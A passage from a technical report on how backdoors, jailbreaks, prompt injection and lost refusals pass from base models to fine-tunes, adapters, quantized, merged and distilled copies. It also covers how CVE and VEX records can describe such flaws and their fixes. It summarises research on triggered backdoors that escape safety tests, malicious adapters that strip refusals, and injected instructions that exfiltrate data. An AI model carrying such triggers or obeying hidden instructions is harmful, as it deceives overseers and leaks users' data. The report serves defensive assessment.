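The rates are much higher when the attacker prepares for the developer's training. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened their backdoors before handing over the models, 22%, 76% and 36% of attempts succeeded after both stages. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports over 99% persistence for a purpose-built backdoor through several rounds of fine-tuning, in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's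 accuracy on that task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a deployer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

### When clean data strengthens a flaw

Experiments so far partly support, for backdoors that nobody has strengthened, what developers often assume: that further training on harmless data removes a flaw. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that harmless data can also have the opposite effect.

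In the researchers' simplest experiment, a model with instructions to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists, and it never answered in German. They then repeated the training with the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 more that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

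Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists work by contrast. In the first set, the name Michael and the number-writing task always occur together, so training can't separate their effects. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the German influence, so training ties the German to the name.

The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour, but is smaller. After training on poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to prompts with the trigger were misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile), up from 4.3% before any training. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. With ordinary prompts, the figure stayed at 4.5%, so a safety test that didn't include the trigger would have missed the change.

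These results are consistent with those of Zhan and colleagues, who trained on clean data after the backdoor was in place. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data in a single training run and did not test clean training afterwards. They also used small models, and the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data, since general instruction data produced no German.

Their experiments do show that testing a dataset on its own can't establish that it is safe to mix with others. Suppose some of the software firm's office documents are poisoned, and a model trained on just those documents behaves normally. Adding clean documents of the same kind could still give F a backdoor that B never had and that no warning about B would cover.

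### Refusals lost in harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe even without tampering. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared public models on Hugging Face with related chat models, using five sets of harmful requests and attacks, and gave each model a safety score out of 100.

In the Llama-3.2-1B family, seven models scored an average of 3.1 points lower on safety than the chat model, ranging from 14 points less safe to 6 points safer. The average drop is 4.9 points if Meta's original model from before the chat training is included, but that model isn't a fine-tune of the chat model. Four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B were 0.7 points safer on average, ranging from 13 points less safe to 18 points safer. The model that gained 18 points also refused many more harmless requests, so part of its gain came from refusing more often.

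Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole. The spread is more informative. A Llama model whose maker had set out to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points, while a Qwen model for coding lost 13.5, so a label such as "coding model" is a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost. Han and Takahashi also compared how each model represented refusal internally, and a close match with the chat model did not reliably mean a small loss. A tool that recovers undeclared lineage by comparing weights may show that two models are related, but a high similarity score doesn't give the insurer evidence that they are equally safe.

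Other experiments found much larger losses. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the attack success rate of audio models from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers specially selected those recordings, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary company should expect.

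The subject of the training data matters too. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports higher attack success rates after fine-tuning on legal or cybersecurity data, while the models' general abilities hardly changed. Results also depend partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how much harmfulness scores varied among five models fine-tuned in similar ways on the same dataset. The software firm would need to test the new model again even if it repeated its fine-tuning with the same documents.

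Further training on harmless data doesn't necessarily fully repair the damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), it restored some of a model's lost safety, but some harmful behaviour remained.

### Adapters

An adapter leaves the base model's files unchanged, and the deployer loads both together. If the insurer used B with an adapter, its main list of components would include B, with a file hash that matched the lab's. This is the closest that models come to the Log4j case, and attacks on the base model can also work on the adapted one. The attack that Tan and colleagues designed to carry over in this way succeeded 66% to 85% of the time on models with adapters, about the same as on full fine-tunes.

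The adapter can also introduce a flaw. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied adapters that perform their task normally but contain a backdoor, while the base model stays clean. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that poisoned training data can reliably produce such adapters, and noted that people often use adapters from public sites after only a quick check.

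One malicious adapter can remove most of a model's refusals. In a test reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 98% to 99% of 99 jailbreak attempts. After the researchers combined its existing adapter with a malicious one, it refused 9% to 10%. An AI-BOM for a product that uses adapters needs a separate entry for each one, because checking the base model for flaws would not reveal a malicious adapter.

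### Quantized copies

Quantization seems to have little effect on attacks that already work. Tan and colleagues quantized fine-tunes of all eight base models in two ways, and the success rate of their attack never changed by more than six points.

The effect on refusals is less consistent. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave Qwen3-4B 300 requests that it should have refused. It complied with 14.7% of them at full precision and 19.0% in INT4, a simple 4-bit format, but only 13.3% in INT8 and 11.0% in AWQ. The increase for INT4 is only 13 more answers out of 300, which could be due to chance. The rate rose more, from 42.7% to 53.7%, in a test of whether the model would go along with requests to deceive.

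*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and also finds mixed results for quantization after training, which is what the volunteer did to F. Quantization-aware training, in which a model adapts to the lower precision during training, tends to weaken safety.

Some flaws appear only in the compressed copy. Agnihotri and colleagues looked for an attack that would work on the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B but not on the original. With the attack, the INT4 version complied with 46% of 426 harmful requests and the original with 33%. Without it, the figures were 44% and 36%, so the attack widened the gap only modestly, mostly by making the original refuse more often. (These rates are higher than the earlier ones partly because a different program judged the answers.) The researchers also cite earlier work in which attackers tampered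 with a model so that it misbehaved only after quantization. The volunteer's copy of F could therefore have a flaw even if the software firm tested F thoroughly and found none.

### Merged and distilled models

A merged model may get a flaw from any of its parents or from the base model they share. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, made ten merges from fine-tunes of each of six base models. Every merge refused plain harmful requests, but a single attack developed on other merges from the same base model succeeded 61% to 89% of the time. The attack succeeded much less often on merges from different base models, which suggests that the weakness came from the shared base.

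The fine-tunes were much harder to attack this way than the merges made from them. Merging may therefore expose weaknesses that are suppressed in the parent models, although the researchers had designed the attack for merges. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes how an attacker could prepare models that are safe on their own but unsafe once someone merges them.

There is less evidence on backdoors in merged models. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which backdoors survived merging or appeared only after it. Most of that work used image classifiers, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in language models.

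In distillation, a flaw can reach the new model (the student) only through the answers of the original (the teacher). This limit often stops a backdoor. According to *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), existing backdoors don't reliably pass to the student, but an attacker who expects distillation can build one that does.

Flaws can pass from teacher to student even when harmful text is removed from the teacher's answers. The German experiment was a form of distillation, and its lists of numbers contained nothing for a filter to catch. That kind of transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that training a model only on another model's harmless answers made jailbreaks transfer better between the two.

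### Inherited and shared weaknesses

An attack can work on two models even when neither descends from the other. Their developers may have used similar training methods and produced the same weakness independently. A search for the descendants of one model would then miss the other.

The clearest evidence comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants hid instructions in the emails, web pages and code that AI agents read. Their attacks succeeded against all 13 models, which dated from 2025 and came from nine companies. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

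The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One group of nearly identical attacks had worked on nine models. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so the results may overstate how easily attacks carry over from one model to another. Attacks carried over much less well to stronger models, and none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

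Similar training is a likely cause. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 open models and found that refusal patterns were stable across sizes and generations within each developer's model family. This suggests that the training a developer does after the initial stage affects refusals more than the model's size or design does.

To tell whether a weakness is inherited from B or common to many models, a tester needs to try the attack on control models unrelated to B. If it works 70% of the time on B's descendants and 10% on the controls, the weakness probably comes from B. If the figures are 70% and 60%, B accounts for little of the risk, and a warning that names only B's descendants would leave out many affected products.

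Experiments with such controls give mixed results on how much the base model matters. Zhe and colleagues found that their attack depended strongly on the base model. Tan and colleagues found a weaker dependence. Attacks usually worked best on fine-tunes of their source model, but they often succeeded more than 60% of the time on fine-tunes of other models. Attacks from one Qwen model even worked better on fine-tunes of a DeepSeek model than on fine-tunes of the Qwen model itself. The base model's importance seems to vary by attack, so results for one attack may not apply to others.

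Lineage is a better guide to planted backdoors. A model unrelated to B is unlikely to respond to a secret phrase planted in B unless it was trained on the same poisoned data. A search of the dataset records could find the shared data if both developers had listed it.

### What descent from an affected model proves

The table summarizes the evidence. "Strong" means several tests on different language models broadly agree. "Moderate" means there is one fairly large test, or several with mixed results. "Weak" means the tests are few, narrow, or run on models other than language models.

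| Step | Attacks found on the base model | Planted backdoors | Loss of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Often persist, usually at a lower rate (moderate) | Usually shrink but remain; purpose-built ones persist (strong) | Common but uneven; some models become safer (strong) |
| Adapters | Persist (moderate) | An adapter can add its own (strong) | A malicious adapter can remove most refusals (weak) |
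| Quantization | Persist almost unchanged (moderate) | Some appear only after quantization (weak) | No consistent effect (moderate) |
| Merging | Persist (moderate) | Can survive or first appear (weak) | Safe parents can produce an unsafe merge (weak) |
| Distillation | May carry over (weak) | Ordinary ones pass unreliably; purpose-built ones can pass (weak) | Little direct evidence |

None of these steps reliably removes a flaw, but the rates vary too much for the insurer to assume that Q has every flaw found in B. The insurer needs to test Q itself, in the compressed form it runs, because a result for B or F may not hold after the next step. If the attack has also worked on unrelated models, the insurer should test its other models too, even those not built on B.

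## What can "affected" mean for a flaw in a model's weights?

The insurer's test of Q produces a number, which might be 12 successful attacks in 300 attempts. A VEX statement has no field for that number. It has to name a vulnerability and give each product one of four statuses, and both are difficult to do for a model flaw.

### CVE identifiers for products and models

The obvious name for such a flaw would be a CVE identifier. The CVE Program authorises companies and other bodies to assign these, and its rules don't exclude AI. According to the program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024), a revision of the rules made them technology-neutral and left much to the assigner's judgment.

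The CVE programme's AI working group asked its members which AI cases should get an identifier, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The group told the Board that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

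NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get CVE identifiers. For any proposed identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it. For most attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both. It compares a model to a database that leaks records because a website passed on an attacker's query. The database worked as designed, and the fault is in the website. NVIDIA makes one possible exception, for backdoors planted through poisoned training data, because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track.

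The answer to the second question is sometimes yes. Some attacks work much better on models from one base than on others, and the deployers of those models would benefit from a shared name to search for. An identifier for "follows hidden instructions" would not help, because every model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe followed some hidden instructions, so the identifier would cover them all. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer.

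Flaws that involve hidden instructions do get CVE identifiers when somebody can attach them to a product. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists such records. One from October 2026 covers GitLab, a platform for software developers, where a user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly have commands run under other people's names. The flaw affects versions from 19.1 up to but not including 19.2.8, with similar ranges for 19.3 and 19.4. Another record, from August 2026, covers a set of Amazon tools for AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step at which a person approves code, and version 0.8.5 fixes this. A deployer can look up both flaws as it would Log4j. But the fixes are in GitLab's and Amazon's code, and the models behind these products may be as easy to mislead as before.

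The record for MoviePilot, a program for managing films and television shows, covers versions up to 3.1.5 and marks every version it doesn't list as affected. GitLab's record treats unlisted versions as safe. MoviePilot's default suits model flaws better, since a new release of a model may well have the same weakness. For a hosted model without version numbers, a date range could replace the version range, and CISA allows date ranges in VEX product identifiers.

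A record can come very close to describing a model flaw. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-4399* concerns a customer chatbot called Millie. Users can phrase a question in a certain way to get answers outside the chatbot's permitted topics, and the description attributes this to bypassing limits from the model's training. But the identifier is for Millie, so a deployer with another chatbot on the same model would find nothing when searching for its own product.

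A flaw in a hosted assistant may get no identifier. The Hacker News reports that a researcher at the security company SafeBreach used phone notifications to pass instructions to Google's Gemini assistant. Google patched the problem, and SafeBreach lists no CVE identifier for it.

### When a coordinator names the model

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, helps vendors respond to vulnerabilities that affect several of them, and publishes vulnerability notes under its own numbering. It has long used a definition of vulnerability broad enough to cover model flaws. The version in the university's 2021 slides, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, and says design decisions can cause one. The slides also raise the question of whether an identifier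 should belong to the learning algorithm or to the trained model.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) now publishes notes about particular models. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak in one hosted model. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers eight services from different companies and shows how badly the standard statuses can fit.

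The text of the second note lists DeepSeek among the services affected by both jailbreaks, but the vendor table below it marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first. DeepSeek's reply called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and didn't deny that the jailbreak worked. So "not affected" here means that the vendor doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability, which is not one of CISA's five justifications. The table lists the other six vendors as "Unknown" because none had sent a statement.

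The machine-readable version, which a scanner would read, is less complete. The CERT Coordination Center supports only two statuses in these files, affected and not affected, so the six vendors with an unknown status are missing. The file gives only one status, which lists DeepSeek's products as known not to be affected by the first jailbreak. Both jailbreaks share the number VU#667211 and neither has a CVE identifier, so a VEX statement that cited VU#667211 would not show which jailbreak it was about.

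The CERT Coordination Center's notes on AI products have fewer such problems. *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026), for example, describes flaws in an assistant that manages people's email and documents, and traces them to named internal tools, such as the one that fetches web pages. A vendor can check whether its product has that tool and what the tool allows, but nobody can check in the same way whether a set of weights contains a jailbreak.

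### Flaw reports and AI vulnerability databases

Some researchers would start with flaws, a broader category than vulnerabilities. Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI called for standard "AI flaw reports", and a paper with that proposal followed in 2025. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working form for such reports. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The definition requires neither a written policy nor an attacker.

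The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and the answers determine the later questions. The form produces a machine-readable report, which the user can send to developers, coordinators and public databases in one step. If the report names a model, the software suggests recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC will review the reports it receives and can issue CVE identifiers and notes where warranted.

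Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 existing reporting systems. The number of fields ranged from seven, in one of OpenAI's forms, to 53, in the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Developers said they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or inside another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. A deployer needs the same details, because a flaw found in a chat website may work differently in an email assistant.

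Flaw reports don't yet solve the insurer's problem. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so a report has no public number unless a recipient assigns one. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so a report about B might reach the lab that made B but not the software firm, the volunteer or the insurer. Developers may also disagree that there is anything to report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that vendors differ widely in whether they acknowledge vulnerabilities specific to AI.

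Public databases of AI flaws could supply the missing numbers. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts and publishes reports about any system, although Longpre and colleagues found that it doesn't coordinate the response among vendors. Companies that sell security tests also run databases. One entry in Promptfoo's database lists the affected models and the share of attacks that worked on each.

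For now, the insurer can create its own identifier, as CISA allows. Each statement must then include or link to a description of the vulnerability. For a model flaw, that description should specify what the attacker can change, what counts as a success, and which set of attacks the tester used. Otherwise two companies could use the same name for different measurements.

### Where "affected" would begin

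The Promptfoo entry lists a small Mistral model, which was vulnerable to 97.81% of the attacks, as "vulnerable". It lists GPT-4o Mini, which was vulnerable to 28.75%, as "partially affected". VEX has no "partially affected" status, so anyone who converted the entry would have to choose between "affected" and "not affected".

Tests with hidden instructions also produce rates, not a yes or no. Dziemian and colleagues reported success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's open models in 2025 and found that agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents built on leading American models. Neither the rates nor the ratio shows where "affected" should begin.

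One option is to count a model as affected if an attack ever works. This is accurate and matches how people treat software, where one working exploit is enough. But nearly every model would then count as affected by nearly every flaw, which wouldn't help a deployer decide which product to deal with first.

"Affected" could also mean that the attack success rate is above a fixed cutoff, such as 1%. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, would count as unaffected by hidden instructions. But an attacker who can send 200 emails, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, has a 63% chance that at least one works. Small tests also can't reliably show which side of a cutoff a model is on. If 3 attempts in 300 succeed, the measured rate is exactly 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. And the rate depends on the test. Agnihotri and colleagues got noticeably different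 figures for one model partly because a different program judged the answers.

A third option is to compare the model with unrelated ones and count it as affected only if its rate is clearly higher. This is the right test for whether a weakness came from B, but not for whether the insurer has a problem, since a weakness that every model shares can do just as much damage.

Whether a product is affected is probably best decided separately for each deployment. A product is affected if one successful attack could cause harm that the deployer would not accept, and nothing outside the model reliably prevents that harm. The success rate helps to decide how urgent the problem is, but a low rate alone never makes a product "not affected". The lab that made B can't apply this rule on a deployer's behalf, because it doesn't know what one successful attack would do in the insurer's email assistant.

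### What a clean test proves

Suppose the insurer runs 300 attacks against its email assistant and none succeeds. It would be natural to write "not affected", but the result is weaker than it looks. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

```text
chance of no success in 300 attempts = (1 - p)^300

set this to 5%:   (1 - p)^300 = 0.05
                  p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
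```

If the true rate were above 1%, a test like this would have less than a 5% chance of producing no successes. The insurer can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate, and no lower. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 similar attempts would produce about 100 successes. The insurer would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes to lower the bound to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%.

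The calculation is valid only if the 300 attempts are independent. If the tester wrote ten hidden instructions and pasted each into 30 emails, the results for each instruction will tend to agree, so the test provides much less information than 300 independent attempts would.

It also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, which isn't true if an attacker adapts. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 works every time and the rest never work. A test of 300 wordings chosen at random would miss the working one 97% of the time, and the insurer's bound would be correct, since the average rate is only 0.01%. But Q is a public file, so an attacker can download it, try wordings until one works, and send the insurer only that one, which will work every time.

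Real attackers and researchers adapt their attacks to the target. Google had strengthened Gemini against hidden instructions after SafeBreach's earlier attacks through calendar invitations, and the notification attack got around the new defences. Tan and colleagues also had far more success against fine-tuned models once they designed an attack to carry over to them. A clean test of known attacks is still useful because many attackers copy them. It should come with the date, the set of attacks and, if possible, a second test in which skilled people try to break the product and adapt as they learn.

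### The five justifications applied to weights

If a clean test can't support "not affected" alone, the insurer needs one of CISA's justifications.

**Component not present.** This justification works when the flaw is specific to B and the insurer knows its model's whole lineage. The clearest case is a backdoor planted in B, provided that the insurer's model wasn't trained on the same poisoned data. Q descends from B but contains none of B's files, so an author who read "component" literally could truthfully write "component not present" for Q. For model flaws, the justification therefore has to mean that the model is neither B nor any descendant of B. It doesn't work for hidden instructions in general, because models unrelated to B follow them too.

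**Vulnerable code not present.** One of CISA's examples is a flaw that developers introduced after the version used in the product. The same reasoning can apply to a model. If someone poisoned B's training data in June and the software firm made F from a March commit of B, the commit hash in F's ancestor entry is good evidence that F lacks the backdoor. Without such a date, the insurer would have to show that Q lacks the behaviour. Nobody can identify the responsible weights and confirm that they are gone, so the insurer would have to rely on tests, which can only put an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs.

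**Vulnerable code not in execute path.** A program may never call a faulty function, but a product that runs a model can't avoid the flaw this way, because the model has no separate function for obeying hidden instructions. The insurer could use this justification for a backup model that it keeps on a server and never loads, much as CISA does for an old program file that a supplier keeps in case it needs to undo an update. If the flaw is that the model sends data to strangers when told to, the insurer could also argue that its product has no way to send data. That stretches CISA's wording, which is about code that never runs. CycloneDX's reason for a missing component, `requires_dependency`, fits better because the attack needs a sending tool that the product lacks.

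**Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary.** This justification would suit a model that turns a company's own meter readings into sentences, where outsiders cannot add text. Few products that read documents qualify, because outsiders write many of the documents. The justification also makes no sense for flaws that need no adversary, such as a tendency to make up facts.

**Inline mitigations already exist.** A filter that lowers the attack success rate from 8% to 0.5% doesn't meet CISA's condition of complete protection, and one that stopped all 300 attempts in a test may still not meet it. A fixed rule in ordinary code can give stronger protection. One of CISA's examples is a product that can verify the output and effects of the faulty component. Suppose a model sorts emails into five folders, and the program rejects any answer except the five folder names. A hidden instruction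 can't make this product send a message, although it can still put an email in the wrong folder.

Every workable justification depends on where the model came from, what text reaches it or what the surrounding program lets it do. Someone can check these facts without measuring how well the model resists an attack.

### Statements for the insurer's two products

The insurer can now write statements about Q. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) warns that attackers hide instructions in documents, emails and websites that AI tools may read, and that the results include stolen data. The insurer creates an identifier, INS-2026-07, for the flaw and describes it as text in a document or email causing the product to take an action the user did not request, such as sending information.

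The document summariser reads only internal documents, but an insurer's internal files are full of text written by outsiders, such as claim letters, garage invoices, medical reports and saved emails. Anyone who makes a claim can add text to these files without breaking into anything. The insurer therefore can't say that an adversary has no control over what the summariser reads. To call the summariser safe, the insurer has to rely on what the summariser is unable to do.

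Even a product that only writes text can leak information. A hidden instruction could make the model add an image to its summary, with confidential details in the image's web address. If the software that shows staff the summary loads images automatically, it sends those details to the attacker. The Hacker News reports a flaw that let attackers use ChatGPT's summaries of web pages for phishing. The conditions for calling a summariser "affected" therefore have to include how it displays its answers.

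The test results below are invented, like the insurer.

| | Document summariser 3.1 | Email assistant 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Status for INS-2026-07** | Not affected | Affected |
| **Justification or action** | Vulnerable code not in execute path | Turn off automatic sending. An employee must check the text and recipient of every message before it goes out. |
| **Conditions** | Q has no tools. The screen shows plain text, with no links or images. No other program acts on the summaries. | The assistant reads mail from outside and can send messages. |
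| **Evidence** | Code review on 1 December 2026. The server can't open outside connections. Hidden instructions in 50 test documents changed nine summaries but caused no other action. | With the mail filter on, none of 300 hidden instructions succeeded. The 95% upper bound is about 1% for similar attacks, and the test included no adaptive attacker. |
| **Expires** | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or display change | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, filter or permissions change |

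The email assistant received a worse status than the summariser, even though it did better in testing. The summariser followed nine of 50 hidden instructions, but the program around it limited their effect to changing the text. The assistant followed none of 300, but if it ever follows one, a stranger may receive customers' medical records.

The nine altered summaries still matter because a sentence in a garage invoice could make the summary omit a sign of fraud, and an employee might then approve the claim. The insurer should create a second identifier for hidden instructions that change what a product writes, list the summariser as affected, and tell staff to read the original documents before they approve a payment. If one public identifier covered both outcomes, the summariser would have to be listed as "affected" as a whole, which would hide the useful difference between the two products.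 People who name model flaws should therefore define them by their effect as well as by the attack.

VEX has no field for an expiry date or for conditions, so the insurer would have to put both in the free-text notes. The date should be in the statement itself because a later correction may never reach every copy. Open WebUI's *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* documents cases in which the CVE Program withdrew an identifier but other databases kept describing the vulnerability as real. Three months is a judgment call, because new attacks appear all the time but a shorter period would mean more testing.

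### Binary or graded statements

Software can act on the existing statuses without human review. CISA designed the justifications to support automatic decisions, so a company can have its scanner hide every finding that a trusted supplier marks "not affected". Companies with thousands of findings need this automation. If the supplier instead wrote "3% of attacks succeed", every customer would have to choose its own cutoff, and the 3% would mean little unless all suppliers used the same attacks and definition of success. A supplier could also pick an easy test.

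There is also a practical argument against finer distinctions. A speaker from the bank Capital One told a July 2026 forum on AI-discovered vulnerabilities that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it (CVE Program, 2026). This is a strong reason to update PyTorch without the debate, but the argument is weaker for model flaws, which often have no quick fix.

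However, a binary status discards most of what a deployer needs. If one harmful success is enough to count as "affected", many products that read outside text and can act on it will keep that status for as long as models follow hidden instructions. Staff will soon ignore a warning that never changes. Another speaker at the forum noted that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether a company should deal with it first. To decide that, the company needs to know whether attackers can reach the flaw in its own systems.

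The CVE Program has taken some steps towards recording conditions. In 2026 it gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* recommends that such labs record the configurations and exposure that an attack requires. It also tells them not to assign an identifier when only an unsupported or unrealistic installation would be open to attack. The pilot covers vulnerabilities that AI finds, and its rules don't address flaws in model weights, but the same information would be useful for those. The format of CVE records is another obstacle because, according to the CVE Board, it lacked fields to show that a product had inherited a flaw from a component, or to give a status like those in VEX.

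A conditional statement, such as "not affected while the product has no tools and displays plain text", still gives a yes or no, and software could check it if the AI-BOM listed the product's tools and display settings in a standard form. A graded statement, such as "affected at 3%", depends on a measurement that may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Of the two, only a conditional statement can justify a "not affected" status, because an attacker may achieve a far higher rate than the test did.

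It therefore makes sense to keep the four statuses and add machine-readable fields for conditions and an expiry date. The evidence should include the success rate, the set of attacks, the number of attempts and the upper bound. A scanner could then handle the status as it does today, reopen the finding when a condition fails or the date passes, and use the rate only to sort affected products. The insurer would deal with the email assistant first, and its scanner would reopen the finding for the summariser as soon as someone gave the summariser a tool.

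## What counts as fixed when there is no patched version?

In ordinary software, "fixed" means that a named release no longer has the flaw. PyTorch 2.6.0, for example, is free of CVE-2025-32434 however it is used. A scanner can check this without running PyTorch, because a version number should identify what CISA calls "a specific code delivery", and every release should have its own SBOM. A hash can then confirm that the files are the ones the maintainers published.

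A new release of a model can also have a version and a hash, but these identify only the files. Nobody can point to the specific change in the weights that stopped the model from following hidden instructions.

The insurer has this problem with its email assistant. Employees now approve every message, and the company wants to turn automatic sending back on. It can choose from five kinds of repair.

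| Repair | Who can apply it | Evidence that it works | What it may break | VEX status and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained release | The model's maker | The same attacks before and after, plus new ones | Other abilities, and products tuned to the old release | Usually "affected": move to the new release. "Fixed" if the maker removed the cause, such as poisoned data. |
| Small add-on | Anyone who runs the weights | The same tests with the add-on loaded | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and earlier add-ons | Usually "affected": load the named add-on. |
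| Filter | The deployer or the provider | Tests by attackers who know about the filter, and a count of harmless messages blocked | Legitimate messages | "Affected": install the named version of the filter. |
| Removal of a tool or permission | The deployer or the application's developer | Code review, and attempts to use what was removed | The feature that needed it | "Fixed" for a new release without it. "Not affected" if it depends on a setting. |
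| Withdrawal | The provider of a hosted model, or each holder of an open one | The old version no longer runs | Improvements that came with the old version | "Affected" for the withdrawn version: go back to an earlier one or stop. |

The first three repairs can be worthwhile, but they usually leave the status at "affected" because they make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. CycloneDX has response codes for some of these actions, including `update`, `rollback` and `workaround_available`, so a scanner can at least sort affected products by what their owners can do.

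### Experiments with small patches

Retraining is slow and expensive, and only the model's maker can usually afford it. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, put the usual pace of major releases at one or two a year and tested a small patch for the time in between. The patch is a prefix of 50 "virtual tokens", which are lists of numbers in the form that the model uses internally for words. The software puts them in front of whatever the user types, and the weights stay the same. The researchers made each patch in three steps:

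1. They collected answers from a safer model to prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour.
2. They trained the prefix to make the flawed model imitate those answers.
3. They trained it further on pairs of answers, so that the safer model's answer became more likely than the flawed model's own.

The patch for Llama-2-7B is 4.71 megabytes, while the whole model is about 13 gigabytes. The table shows results for toxic language. The toxic rate is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic answer in several tries, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

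| Model | Toxic rate before | Toxic rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

Aya-23 improved the most but also had the largest losses elsewhere. Its overall score fell by more than five points, and its score on computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%.

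In another experiment, patches reduced the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak from 100% to zero on three models that the researchers had deliberately made too compliant. But the reported measures were attack success and fluency, and a patch that made the model refuse every request in fluent prose could do well on both.

The patches also interfere with each other, which software updates normally don't. A patch against toxic language brought Llama-2-7B's toxic rate down to 43% in one test. When Arif and colleagues trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, the toxic rate rose to 58%, even though they mixed in examples from the first round. After a third round of training, on refusing harmful requests, it was 85%. Averaging separately trained patches removed nearly all the benefit. A deployer that adds a second patch therefore has to test the first repair again, and any earlier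 statement about that repair shouldn't count until it does.

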